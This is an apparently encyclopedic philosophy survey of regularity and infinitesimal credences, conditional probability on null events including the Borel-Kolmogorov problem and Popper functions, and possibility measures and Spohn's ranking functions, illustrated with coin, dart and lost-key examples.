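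Anyone who wants x to be positive must reject either the independence in step 2 or the equality in step 3. Most of Williamson's critics reject the equality. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends the equality with two premises about physics: the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, and the laws together with local circumstances determine the chance of an event. If both are true, starting a second later cannot change the chance of an endless run. Lewis himself held that credences should generally follow known chances, so the conclusion applies to credences too.

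### Are the two runs really alike?

Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the runs differ physically, since the later tosses take up only some of the times that the whole sequence does. She later suggested to Parker that the whole sequence might count as lasting longer, and that this could make a physical difference, as it does when a rod is heated for longer. But both sequences go on forever, so this requires a non-standard notion of duration on which removing one second from an infinite time makes it shorter. It also means that someone could change the probability of endless heads by starting the tosses a second earlier.

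Howson (2016) claims in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that Williamson made an elementary mistake. In the sample space of infinite sequences, H₁ contains one outcome, heads every time. H₂ contains two, because the first toss can land either way. A set with one member cannot have the same structure as a set with two, so in Howson's view step 3 is unjustified. He also appeals to the match between sequences of tosses and the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 1. If every such number can have an infinitesimal probability, he argues, it would be strange if the same assignment became impossible just because the digits were called "heads" and "tails".

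Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical events, and that the sets only represent them. One could describe winning the lottery as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna for lunch", but lunch would still be irrelevant to winning. The first toss is just as irrelevant to H₂. This seems to me the right reading of Williamson, whose argument matches each toss in one run with the next toss in the other.

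Howson's point about the numbers from 0 to 1 shows that a consistent model can give H₂ twice the probability of H₁, but Williamson claims that such a model would misdescribe the coin.

Howson accepts that his own view has a drawback. In standard probability theory, moving every toss in a fair sequence along by one place leaves all probabilities unchanged, and he concludes that this can fail when probabilities are hyperreal. He doubts that mathematicians will mind, because they mostly use hyperreals as a calculating aid for ordinary problems. He may be right, but their use as a calculating aid doesn't settle what credence to have in an endless run of heads. Howson returned to the dispute in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument: Refuted Prior to Publication?* (2019).

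In 2018, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers objected on different grounds, arguing that Williamson confuses two models. The first place in each sequence stands for the first toss in one model and for the second toss in the other. The sequence "heads, heads, heads, …" has the same infinitesimal probability in both models, but it represents H₁ in the first and H₂ in the second. They say that Williamson mistakes this harmless match between models for an equality within one model.

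Parker finds no such confusion in Williamson's text. Step 3 is the claim that H₁ and H₂ should have equal probabilities in any single accurate model, because they are physically alike. But every regular model gives H₂ a higher probability, because H₂ includes every outcome in H₁ plus one more. The three critics can keep their model, but only if they give up the principle that physically similar events have equal probabilities.

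A more recent defence of regularity, *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), questions whether there is any physical event to compare. An infinite sequence of tosses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is already a mathematical model, so an appeal to the physical likeness of H₁ and H₂ treats features of the model as facts about the world. Nobody will ever toss a coin forever, but this also weakens the case for infinitesimals, because regularity needed them only for idealised examples like this one.

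The independence assumption in step 2 is also disputed. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) cites a puzzle by David Builes about the probability that the first toss lands heads, given that only finitely many tosses in the infinite sequence do. Whether the number of heads is finite depends only on the other tosses, since one more head cannot make a finite number infinite. If the tosses are perfectly independent, the probability must therefore be ½. But Builes argues that it should be lower, because almost all the tosses land tails if only finitely many land heads. If he is right, intuitions about independence that work for finite sequences can mislead us about infinite ones. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, which aims to defend the view that every set of outcomes has a chance, admits that giving up independence here is counterintuitive.

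### Darts and rotations

Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, looks for the same conflict in a single event in a small region of space, because someone might think endless coin tossing is too strange to settle anything.

In the simplest version, a dart lands on a round board, and a line from the centre through the dart meets the rim at one point. We mark a starting point on the rim, then keep going round in the same direction forever, marking a new point every radian (about 57 degrees). A full turn is 2π radians, and because π is irrational, no two marks land on the same point. We call the set of all these marks C.

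Now rotate C by one radian. Each mark moves to the position of the next, so the rotated set contains every mark except the starting point. If the throw favours no direction, C and its rotated copy have the same probability. But C is just the copy plus the starting point, so by the ordinary addition rule

P(C) = P(copy) + P(starting point).

The starting point must therefore have probability zero. The argument uses only finite additivity, and it applies to hyperreal probabilities as well as real ones. A regularist must say that no throw can be perfectly unbiased in direction, however badly the thrower aims.

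Parker uses a similar construction on a line to show that a regular probability must sometimes differ between two sets of exactly the same shape, even when neither contains the other. This blocks the reply that C ought to be more probable than its copy because it contains the copy and one more point. The construction starts at 0 and repeatedly moves right by a fixed irrational distance less than 1, subtracting 1 whenever a step would pass 1. Moving every point in the resulting set one step along gives the same set without its first point, so a regular probability must give the moved set a lower value. Some of the points moved right and others moved left, so the probability of at least one of these two groups must have changed. If that group is cut into pieces small enough that none overlaps its new position, at least one piece must also change probability when it moves.

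This result is stronger than Williamson's because the usual replies don't apply. It involves one throw instead of infinitely many, and the two sets differ only in location. Parker concludes that a regularist about objective chances must hold that the laws of nature differ from place to place, that they do not determine chances, or that events like these have no chances. Regularity about credences forbids giving symmetrical sets equal credence, even when a person's information is perfectly symmetrical.

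A regularist can still reply that real darts may not have exact positions, and Parker concedes that he doesn't know whether any physical quantity does. In the later paper he adds that a committed regularist could say the known laws are wrong by infinitesimal amounts, which no experiment could detect. Symmetry and regularity are also compatible in some cases. Four quarter turns bring a dartboard back to where it started, so a quarter turn can't move a set of points onto only part of itself, and this particular conflict doesn't arise. In his 2020 paper, Pruss works out exactly which groups of symmetries a regular hyperreal probability can respect.

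### Too many outcomes

Alan Hájek in 2012 and Pruss in 2013 raised a separate objection that does not rely on symmetry. They argued that whatever set of numbers someone chooses as probabilities, some sample space has too many outcomes for each to get a probability above zero.

Regularity can't hold if the sample space has more outcomes than the chosen number system has numbers. Suppose the outcomes are arranged in a line, and each is paired with the event that the result comes before it in the line. For any two of these events, one contains every outcome in the other and at least one more, so regularity requires it to have a higher probability. The events therefore all need different probabilities, and there aren't enough numbers. This applies to any fixed system of hyperreals, because there is always a larger set that could be the sample space.

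Thomas Hofweber replied in 2014 that the number system doesn't have to be chosen before the sample space. For any given sample space, one can choose a hyperreal system large enough to give it a regular probability. This preserves regularity for each sample space separately, but then no single scale of credence works for every subject, as the real numbers from 0 to 1 were supposed to.

As Howson notes, Pruss also argued in 2012 that people with infinitesimal credences can sometimes predict how their own credences will change. For example, if a fair coin lands heads, an official draws a ticket from the fair infinite lottery. If it lands tails, she uses a lottery in which ticket 1 has probability 1/2, ticket 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. She then announces the number but not the result of the toss. Any number has an ordinary positive probability given tails but only an infinitesimal one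 given heads, so anyone who updates on it becomes almost certain of tails. Before the draw, a person therefore has credence 1/2 in heads but already knows that this credence will soon fall to almost zero. Infinitesimals are not the only cause, because the same thing happens if each ticket in the fair lottery has probability zero. The problem comes from allowing that lottery, which requires giving up countable additivity.

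### Could a person have an infinitesimal credence?

Easwaran's own objection is that hyperreals contain far more detail than anyone's state of mind. In Williamson's two-coin example, H₂ seems more likely than H₁ because it requires one fewer head, but an endless run of heads with the second coin seems neither more nor less likely than either of them. If H₂ has a higher hyperreal probability than H₁, though, the probability of the second coin's run must differ from at least one of theirs. Easwaran instead gives all three events probability zero and compares them by which outcomes they contain. H₂ counts as more likely than H₁, and the second coin's run is not comparable with either.

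It is also unclear which infinitesimal the endless run of heads should have. The hyperreals include infinitely large whole numbers, so we can imagine a sequence of N tosses, where N is one of these numbers. If all N tosses land heads, then so do all the ordinary ones, which suggests that the endless run has a probability of at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal, some infinitely large N makes 1/2ᴺ larger. The probability would therefore have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists. Easwaran attributes this failure to the fact that the ordinary whole numbers cannot be singled out as a set within the hyperreal system, so the system gives no way to calculate a probability for "every ordinary toss lands heads".

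A defender could say that a person's credence has some infinitesimal value even though no calculation produces it. Easwaran's main argument is directed at this reply:

- A person's credences depend on the physical facts.
- That dependence is not so complicated that standard set theory needs the axiom of choice to prove that it exists. (The axiom of choice asserts that certain sets and functions exist without describing how to construct them.)
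- Real numbers are enough to describe all physical quantities.
- Without the axiom of choice, set theory cannot prove that any function takes real numbers as inputs and gives infinitesimals as outputs.

It follows that nobody has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary claim, meaning one that doesn't itself mention hyperreals. The last premise is a mathematical result, and the first is widely accepted. The second and third are more open to dispute. For example, if voltages in the brain could have hyperreal values, perhaps credences could too. But a regularist who argues this way is making a claim about physics to save a norm of rationality, and would need independent evidence for that claim.

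Easwaran doesn't extend this conclusion to every theory of infinitesimals. In 1960, before Robinson's work, Rudolf Carnap sketched a different one, in which adding a much smaller infinitesimal to a larger one leaves the larger one unchanged. Easwaran thinks such systems deserve study, but that whether they save regularity is largely a matter of terminology. One person may say that an endless run of heads has a tiny positive probability, and another that it has probability zero but is still possible. If they agree about every bet, comparison and update, they have the same credences and are only writing them down differently.

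## How can one condition on an event of probability zero?

Someone who gives an event probability zero may still need to reason about what follows if it happens. The standard rule for such reasoning is the ratio formula:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. If P(A) is zero, P(A and B) is also zero, so the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A) gives 0/0, which is undefined.

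### Obvious answers that the formula misses

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that many of these conditional probabilities nevertheless have obvious values. Suppose a dart lands at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1. Given that it landed on 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely 1/2. But the two points together have probability zero, so the ratio formula gives no answer. The mathematician Émile Borel gave an older example, in which a point is chosen at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point is on the equator, it is in the western hemisphere with probability 1/2, although the equator has no area and therefore has probability zero.

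The problem also arises with a single die. A player who sees an odd number come up lowers her credence in "even" to zero. She should still agree that the probability of "even" given "even" is 1, but the formula now requires dividing by zero. The same problem arises for objective chance. If a coin landed heads at noon, many philosophers would say that at 12:01 the chance that it landed tails is zero. Yet the chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, should be 1.

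Hájek argues that the ratio formula is an attempt to capture what people already meant by conditional probability, so it can be wrong in a way that a stipulated definition cannot. People judged how likely one thing is given another long before anyone wrote down a formula. He still keeps the formula as a constraint. If both probabilities in the ratio have exact values and P(A) is above zero, the conditional probability must equal their ratio.

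Another approach is to give each point an infinitesimal probability ε. The probability that the dart hit a particular point, given that it hit either that point or one other, is then ε/(2ε), which is 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal ε is. That matters little here, since ε cancels, but this approach also faces the problems with symmetry that Williamson and Parker raised.

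### Conditioning on a variable

A more traditional repair uses limits. The equator has no area, but a thin strip around it does, so one can apply the ratio formula to the strip and let it shrink. If the strip has the same width all the way round, the probability of being in the western half is 1/2. But Hájek points out that the strip can also be wider in the west than in the east. If it stays twice as wide in the west while it shrinks to the equator, the probability is 2/3.

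Kolmogorov knew about the zero denominator and proposed a more systematic remedy. He conditioned on a variable, such as the result of a measurement, rather than on a single event, and defined a conditional probability for each value the variable could take.

Suppose a device picks two numbers X and Y, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and we want the probability that X + Y is greater than 1, given the exact value of Y. Kolmogorov's method looks for a function g that gives a probability g(y) for each possible value y. The function must satisfy one requirement. Integrating g over any range of Y must give the ordinary probability that Y falls in that range and X + Y is greater than 1. In this case g(y) = y works. For values of Y below 1/2, the integral is

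∫ y dy from 0 to 1/2 = 1/8,

and 1/8 is also the area of the part of the unit square where Y is below 1/2 and X + Y is above 1. The other ranges work out in the same way. So if Y is exactly 0.3, the probability is 0.3, even though "Y is exactly 0.3" is a null event. The requirement is the ratio formula multiplied out, P(B given A) × P(A) = P(A and B), with an integral in place of the product.

A theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists if probabilities are countably additive, but there can be more than one. Changing g at a single point leaves every integral the same, so a function with g(0.3) = 0.9 and g(y) = y everywhere else also meets Kolmogorov's requirement, although mathematicians naturally prefer the smooth version. Hájek mentions a further difficulty: conditioning on different variables can give different answers to what looks like the same question.

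### The Borel-Kolmogorov problem

Suppose we learn that the device picked the same number twice, so that X = Y. What is the probability that X is greater than 1/2?

We could have learned that X = Y by measuring the difference X − Y and finding that it is 0. The points of the unit square where the difference is within 0.01 of zero form a narrow band along the diagonal. Rotating the square by 180 degrees leaves the band unchanged but swaps the part where X is above 1/2 with the part where X is below 1/2, so each part has half the band's area. This remains true as the band narrows, so the conditional probability that X is above 1/2 is 1/2.

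We could also have measured the ratio X/Y and found that it is 1. The points where the ratio is within 0.01 of 1 form a wedge, because one per cent of a small number is smaller than one per cent of a large one. The wedge is 0.002 wide where Y is 0.1 and 0.018 wide where Y is 0.9. About 74.9 per cent of its area has X above 1/2. As the wedge narrows, its width stays proportional to y, and the share approaches

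∫ 2y dy from 1/2 to 1 = 3/4.

Yet X − Y = 0 and X/Y = 1 describe the same diagonal line, except at the corner where both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. Kolmogorov's method gives 1/2 if we condition on the difference and 3/4 if we condition on the ratio. In the original version of the problem, the line is a great circle on a sphere. If we condition on latitude, treating the circle as an equator, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on it. If we condition on longitude, treating the circle as a pair of opposite meridians, the point is less likely to be near the poles, because the strips between neighbouring meridians narrow there.

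The Borel-Kolmogorov problem also affects Hájek's dart example, where the obvious probability that the dart is on 1/4, given that it is on 1/4 or 3/4, is 1/2. Suppose an instrument displays the dart's position x if x is at most 1/2, and displays 2x − 5/4 otherwise. It then reads 1/4 exactly when the dart is on 1/4 or 3/4. But a reading within 0.01 of 1/4 comes from a stretch of length 0.02 around 1/4 or a stretch of length 0.01 around 3/4, so conditioning on the reading in this way gives 1/4 a probability of 2/3. The answer 1/2 assumes that we learned the dart was on one of the two points in a way that treats them equally. Hájek says his argument needs only that these questions have answers, whatever the answers are, but the Borel-Kolmogorov problem makes that doubtful too. His die and coin examples are unaffected, because the probability of "even" given "even" is 1 however we calculate it.

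Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, defends Kolmogorov's view that the answer is relative to the variable. He argues that how a person represents an event can rationally affect her credences, just as someone in the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example can have different beliefs about the morning star and the evening star although both are Venus. But the person in Frege's example doesn't know that the two stars are the same, whereas simple algebra shows that a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 are equivalent. Rescorla's view therefore requires that how an event is represented can matter even to someone who knows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

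Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei, in *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, also side with Kolmogorov, arguing that his theory is the proper way to conditionalise in general and covers null events, including those in the Borel-Kolmogorov problem. On this view, the breakdown of the ratio formula shows a limit of the formula, not a conflict between mathematics and intuition.

Meehan and Zhang (2020) argue in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* that switching from Kolmogorov's mathematics to another theory won't solve the problem, because the same puzzle arises for physical chances in any formalism, for example when a projectile hits an obstacle. Their own solution draws on how scientists have treated such cases.

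For learning, at least, it seems acceptable that conditional probabilities depend on a choice of variable. We get evidence that X = Y from some measurement, which might show that the difference is below 0.01 or that the ratio is within one per cent of 1. These are different pieces of evidence, and each has positive probability. In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla examines Kolmogorov's method as a rule for updating credences and asks whether people who follow it can avoid sets of bets that guarantee a loss, including when they have become certain of something false. Pure supposition is more troublesome, because when someone says "suppose that X = Y", there is no measurement to determine which variable to use.

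### Taking conditional probability as basic

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it as a ratio. Zero denominators are only part of his case, because sometimes there is no denominator at all. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads given that Joe tosses it is 1/2, but we may have no credence about whether Joe will toss it. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives the probability that a particle will be "spin-up" if an experimenter measures it, but not the probability that the experimenter will choose to do so.

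One objection is that we can know a ratio without knowing the two numbers in it. If two children balance on a seesaw, for example, we know that they weigh the same without knowing what either weighs. Hájek replies that the children do have weights. If a person has no credence at all, not even zero, that Joe will toss the coin, then there is no number to divide by, not even an unknown one.

On this approach, a probability function takes two events from the start, one to be assessed and one to suppose. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published axioms for such functions in 1955. In the version that Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives, they amount to the following:

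- Given U, the probability of U is 1.
- Given U, the probabilities of two events that cannot occur together add up.
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U).

The philosopher Karl Popper's system has a slightly more general form of the last rule:

P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

An ordinary probability is now the special case in which the condition C is the whole sample space. In that case, if P(B) is above zero, dividing both sides of Popper's rule by P(B) gives the ratio formula. If P(B) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 equals some number times 0, which is true whatever the number is. So the dart's probability can be 1/2, as Hájek wants, but the axioms also allow 2/3. For X = Y, the axioms require a single answer because the diagonal is one event however we describe it, but they don't determine whether that answer is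 1/2, 3/4 or something else.

Rényi's three rules also leave open which events can serve as conditions. Popper functions, as Halpern defines them, must meet extra requirements, including that if an event can be a condition, so can any event that contains it. Halpern shows why this matters with an example in which there are four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and only pairs can be conditions. Given that one of the pair occurs, a and b are equally likely, c and d are equally likely, c is twice as likely as a, and b is twice as likely as d. Each pair obeys the rules separately, but the last three comparisons together imply that b is four times as likely as a, which contradicts the first. The rules exclude this inconsistency only if a larger event, such as the set of all four outcomes, can also be a condition.

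### Sequences of measures

There is a simple recipe for building a Popper function. Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, illustrate it with a coin whose edge is half amber and half blue. They treat landing on the edge as a null event. We need two ordinary probability measures:

| | heads | tails | amber edge | blue edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first measure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
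| second measure | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

To find the probability of B given A, we apply the ratio formula to the first measure in the table that gives A a positive probability. If A is the coin landing on its edge, the first measure gives A probability zero, so we use the second, and the probability of amber is 1/2. If A is the coin landing either heads or on amber, we use the first measure, and the probability of heads is 1.

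Halpern explains the sequence as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. A person relies on the first hypothesis until she observes something it gave probability zero, and then falls back on the second. With a related aim in artificial intelligence, *The Probability of a Possibility* (Boutilier, 1993) uses counterfactual probabilities to let a system revise its beliefs after learning a sentence that had probability zero.

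Economists call such a sequence a lexicographic probability system because it ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, using later measures only to break ties. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) wanted a theory of choice in which conditional probabilities exist for every event and nobody chooses a weakly dominated action. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. For example, keeping a free ticket that pays out on a null event weakly dominates giving it away. The two options are tied under the first measure, but keeping the ticket is better under a later measure that gives the event positive probability. Game theorists need the conditional probabilities because a player may have to plan for a move that she was certain her opponent would not make.

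Halpern compares Popper functions with these sequences and with infinitesimal probabilities. With finitely many outcomes, every Popper function comes from exactly one sequence whose measures give positive probability to separate sets of outcomes, as in the table. To recover the sequence, we find the smallest event with probability 1, suppose that it did not occur, find the smallest event with probability 1 under that supposition, and continue until no permitted conditions are left. With infinitely many outcomes, a similar correspondence holds if the Popper functions and the measures are countably additive, though the measures have to be separated less strictly. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn first proved this in 1986.

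The correspondence can fail without countable additivity. In the fair lottery on the whole numbers, given that the winner is in a finite set of n tickets, each ticket in the set should have probability 1/n. For the sequence to match this, some measure in it would have to give every ticket the same positive probability, and the total would exceed 1. Rényi's theory can handle this lottery because his measures need not add up to 1. One of them can count the tickets in a set, so that a set of five tickets gets the value 5 and the set of all tickets gets infinity. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, also give fair infinite lotteries as a reason to look beyond the standard theory.

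Multiplying the first measure by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then adding them, turns the table into infinitesimal probabilities. Heads then has probability (1 − ε)/2 and amber has probability ε/2. The ratio formula works again and gives amber a probability of 1/2 given an edge landing. Given heads or amber, it gives heads a probability of 1 − ε, where the Popper function gives exactly 1. With finitely many outcomes, sequences and infinitesimals can represent the same rankings of bets. With infinitely many outcomes, infinitesimals can represent more. For instance, they can give each ticket in the lottery probability ε, which no sequence can match. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) uses Halpern's examples to make the same point about preferences.

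Popper functions are less expressive than infinitesimals and, with finitely many outcomes, less expressive than sequences of measures. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely according to the first measure, and the second measure gives all its weight to one of them. A person with this sequence prefers a one-euro bet on the favoured outcome to a one-euro bet on the other, but prefers the other bet if it pays €1.01. No Popper function on the two outcomes can represent these preferences.

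### Null events and excluded events

A Popper function can nevertheless distinguish null events from excluded ones, which an ordinary probability measure cannot do. Suppose we add a fifth outcome to the coin's sample space, in which the coin vanishes in mid-air, and both measures give it zero. "Edge" and "vanishes" then both have ordinary probability zero. But of these two, we can condition only on "edge", because no measure in the sequence gives "vanishes" a positive value. (In some versions of the theory, every statement has probability 1 given an excluded event, much as everything follows from a contradiction.) Similarly, a Popper function could allow conditioning on an endless run of heads while excluding a coin that shows a square circle.

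We can also use conditional probabilities to compare null events with each other. If the dart's probability of landing on 1/4 is 1/2 given that it landed on 1/4 or 3/4, the two points are equally likely in a stronger sense than both having probability zero. If we number the measures in the sequence from zero, an event's place in the sequence also roughly indicates how surprising it would be, much like its rank under a ranking function.

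The modeller still decides which events can be conditioned on, just as she decides which outcomes belong in the sample space, so none of this derives possibility from probability. Halpern notes that she might choose only events that someone could observe. An event she left out would then be one that nobody could observe, but it might still be possible.

### Costs

Primitive conditional probability complicates independence. In the standard theory, two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and for events with positive probability this is equivalent to P(A given B) = P(A). The equivalence fails for events with probability zero. If A has probability zero, the first equation holds for every B, including A itself, because both sides are zero. But the probability of A given A is 1, so by the second equation A is not independent of itself. Fitelson and Hájek (2017), in *Declarations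 of independence*, accept this and conclude that the conventional wisdom about independence needs rethinking.

Wheeler and Cozman raise a more practical problem. Suppose someone tosses the amber and blue coin and then tosses a second coin. If the first lands heads, two-thirds of the second coin's edge is blue. If it lands tails, one-third is blue, and if it lands on its edge, half is. Heads and tails are always equally likely, and landing on an edge always has probability zero. These facts don't determine the probability that the first coin landed heads and the second landed on blue, given that exactly one of the two landed on its edge, even though they look like a complete description. Any value from 0 to 2/3 is consistent with them.

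If each coin landed on its edge with probability 0.001, we could multiply the probabilities along each path and get exactly 1/6. But when an edge landing has probability zero, so does every path that includes one, and the description doesn't determine which of these paths is least unlikely. The answer is 2/3 if "heads, then edge" comes before all the others in the sequence of measures, and 0 if the paths that begin with an edge landing come first.

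Their second example shows that assumptions about independence need not determine the conditional probability. Two scientific hypotheses each have probability 1/2. One expert is certain that a first test succeeds exactly when the first hypothesis is true, another is certain of the same for a second test and the second hypothesis, and a third is certain that a joint test succeeds exactly when both hypotheses are true. The first two tests succeed and the joint test fails, so at least one expert was wrong. Under each of the four kinds of independence Wheeler and Cozman consider, the probability of the first hypothesis given these results can be either 0 or 1. Three of the four also allow 1/2, but the fourth does not, so a person who adopts it cannot be evenly undecided about the hypothesis.

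That wide range is not absurd, since the example gives no information about which expert is most likely to be mistaken. It is mainly a problem for people who take conditional probability as basic and also insist that every probability has a precise value. They can demand further judgements until only one function is left, but a standard model supplies those judgements automatically. Wheeler and Cozman think it is better to accept imprecision and work with sets of conditional probability functions.

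Repeated learning is also a problem for Popper and Rényi's functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spohn criticises them for lacking a complete account of how beliefs change. A person who learns that the coin landed on its edge can adopt the probabilities given that event. If she then finds out that she misread it and the coin landed heads, she has to condition on "edge and heads", which contains no outcomes. Her original function covered both edge landings and heads, but she can't recover the probabilities given heads from her new one.

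## How does conditional possibility differ from conditional probability?

Nora has lost her door key. She thinks it is probably in her coat, though it might be in her bag. She is sure she didn't leave it in the front door, and she would never seriously consider that it has vanished. Her credences in these four cases are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. She then searches the coat and the bag and finds nothing, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 for the conditional probability that the key is in the front door. But almost anyone in her position would look there next rather than conclude that the key had vanished.

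Conditional possibility can describe this step. In its simplest form, it is a yes-or-no matter. B is possible given A if both hold in at least one open world, meaning a world the person hasn't ruled out. It is hard to decide which worlds are open. If only the coat and bag worlds are open, the failed search leaves Nora with none. Van Eijck and Li (2017) address the same case in *Conditional Belief, Knowledge and Probability*. In their logic of belief, they decide "somewhat arbitrarily" that someone who supposes what she knows to be false believes nothing under that supposition.

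Nora could also count the front door as an open possibility. This correctly makes the front door possible and vanishing impossible after the failed search. But before the search, the door would have been as open a possibility as the coat, even though she was sure the key wasn't there. A single list of open worlds can't show both that she has dismissed the door and that she would consider it if the search failed. Spohn (2013), in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, raises the same problem with representing a person's state of mind by the set of everything she believes. She can add new information that fits her beliefs, but the set doesn't determine which beliefs she should give up when the information contradicts them. Both theories below solve this by grading the worlds.

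| | coat | bag | front door | vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| possibility degree | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |

### Possibility and necessity measures

The economist G. L. S. Shackle first used grades of this kind, which he called degrees of potential surprise. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, arrived at graded possibility independently in 1978 while studying vague language. If someone hears only that Sophia is tall, then on Zadeh's account the possibility of each height is the degree to which a person of that height counts as tall. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade then developed the idea into a general theory of uncertainty.

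The theory starts with a possibility distribution π, which gives each world a degree from 0 (excluded) to 1 (fully possible). At least one world must have degree 1, since one of them is actual. The possibility of an event is the highest degree among its worlds, so

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

The possibility that the key is in the bag or the front door is therefore 0.4, the same as for the bag alone.

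Each possibility measure has a partner, the necessity measure, which grades how far the information implies an event:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

The necessity of "coat" is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, and that of "coat or bag" is 0.8. Possibility needs this second measure because, unlike with probability, the value for A doesn't always determine the value for "not A". If Nora had no idea whether she had taken the bag out with her, both answers could have possibility 1 and necessity 0. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both have a credence of 1/2 in heads, and a single probability doesn't show which of them is ignorant.

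A high degree of possibility means only that little counts against an event, so Norton's objection that ignorance can't establish possibility seems to apply. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, describe another measure, "guaranteed possibility", which partly meets this objection by recording positive evidence. For an event, it takes the lowest degree among the worlds where the event occurs instead of the highest, so it is high only if the evidence supports every one of those worlds. For example, the prices that regulations allow for a product are possible in the ordinary sense, while the prices at which shops have actually sold it are possible in the guaranteed sense.

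### Conditioning by minimum and by division

The first rule for conditional possibility comes from Ellen Hisdal, who published it in 1978. As *Bipolar Possibilistic Representations* (2013) gives it, the conditional degree must satisfy

Π(A and B) = min(Π(B given A), Π(A)).

This is the rule P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A) with a minimum in place of the product. Let A be the result of Nora's search, that the key is neither in the coat nor in the bag, so Π(A) is 0.2. Let x be the possibility of an explanation given A. For the front door, the smaller of x and 0.2 must be 0.2, so x can be anything from 0.2 to 1. Dubois and Prade choose the greatest solution, so that each event remains as possible as the equation allows. The front door therefore gets 1. For vanishing, the smaller of x and 0.2 must be 0, so x is 0.

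The other common rule keeps the product, which turns conditioning into division:

Π(B given A) = Π(A and B) / Π(A).

The front door gets 0.2/0.2, or 1, and vanishing gets 0/0.2, or 0. The two rules give the same result for the failed search. Both select the third world and keep the fourth excluded, which the ratio formula could not do.

The two rules give different results if Nora has searched only the coat. Both make the bag fully possible, but the minimum rule leaves the front door at 0.2, while division raises it to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The minimum rule uses only the order of the degrees, so it still makes sense if the numbers only rank outcomes from less to more possible, whereas division requires the ratios between them to be meaningful.

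*Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation* (2013) argues for division because, of the rules it compares, only division supports a proper notion of independence. Suppose rain has possibility 0.2 and has nothing to do with where the key is. Under the minimum rule, the greatest solution of Hisdal's equation is 1 if Π(A and B) equals Π(A), and Π(A and B) otherwise. The bag's degree given rain is therefore either 1 or something below 0.2, so it can't stay at 0.4. If it rains, Nora has to change her opinion about the bag, even though the weather is irrelevant. Under division, the possibility of "bag and rain" can be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.4 again. This seems a decisive reason to prefer division wherever the degrees can meaningfully be multiplied and divided.

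*Conditional Independence and Markov Properties in Possibility Theory* (2013) sets out a general scheme in which the minimum and the product are two choices from a family of operations. One of the others, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, works badly here. It combines a and b into a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. After the failed search, its greatest solution for vanishing is 0.8, since 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 is 0. A world that Nora had excluded would become almost fully possible just because something surprising had happened.

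With the minimum or with division, an excluded event stays excluded as long as the condition isn't itself excluded. *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013) notes this for the minimum. If Nora had to suppose that the key had vanished, division would give 0/0. Any number would satisfy Hisdal's equation, and its greatest solution would make every event fully possible, including the key's being in her coat. Possibility theory therefore has a zero-denominator problem too, but only when the condition is excluded, not whenever it has probability zero.

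### Ranking functions

Spohn's ranking functions measure disbelief, so the numbers run the other way. A world that the person doesn't disbelieve at all has rank 0, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0, because nobody can consistently disbelieve everything. The rank of an event is the lowest rank among its worlds, so the rank of "bag or front door" is 1. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

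rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A).

After the failed search, the front door has rank 2 − 2 = 0, and vanishing still has rank ∞. Nora no longer disbelieves that the key is in the door. Since that is now the only world with rank 0, she believes it.

*On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (2013) reports Dubois and Prade's observation that a rank is in effect the negative logarithm of a possibility degree, so subtracting ranks corresponds to dividing possibility degrees. If the degree for the front door were 0.16 instead of 0.2, the last two rows of the table would convert exactly into each other, since 0.4 is 0.4¹ and 0.16 is 0.4².

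Spohn would object to the ∞. He allows only finite ranks for any proposition that contains a world, because he thinks nothing could correct a maximal disbelief. In his version, Nora must give vanishing a large finite rank or leave it out of the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version that permits infinite ranks and calls a ranking function regular if only the empty set has one. This is the same requirement as regularity for credences, but it is much easier to meet because ranks don't have to add up to a fixed total.

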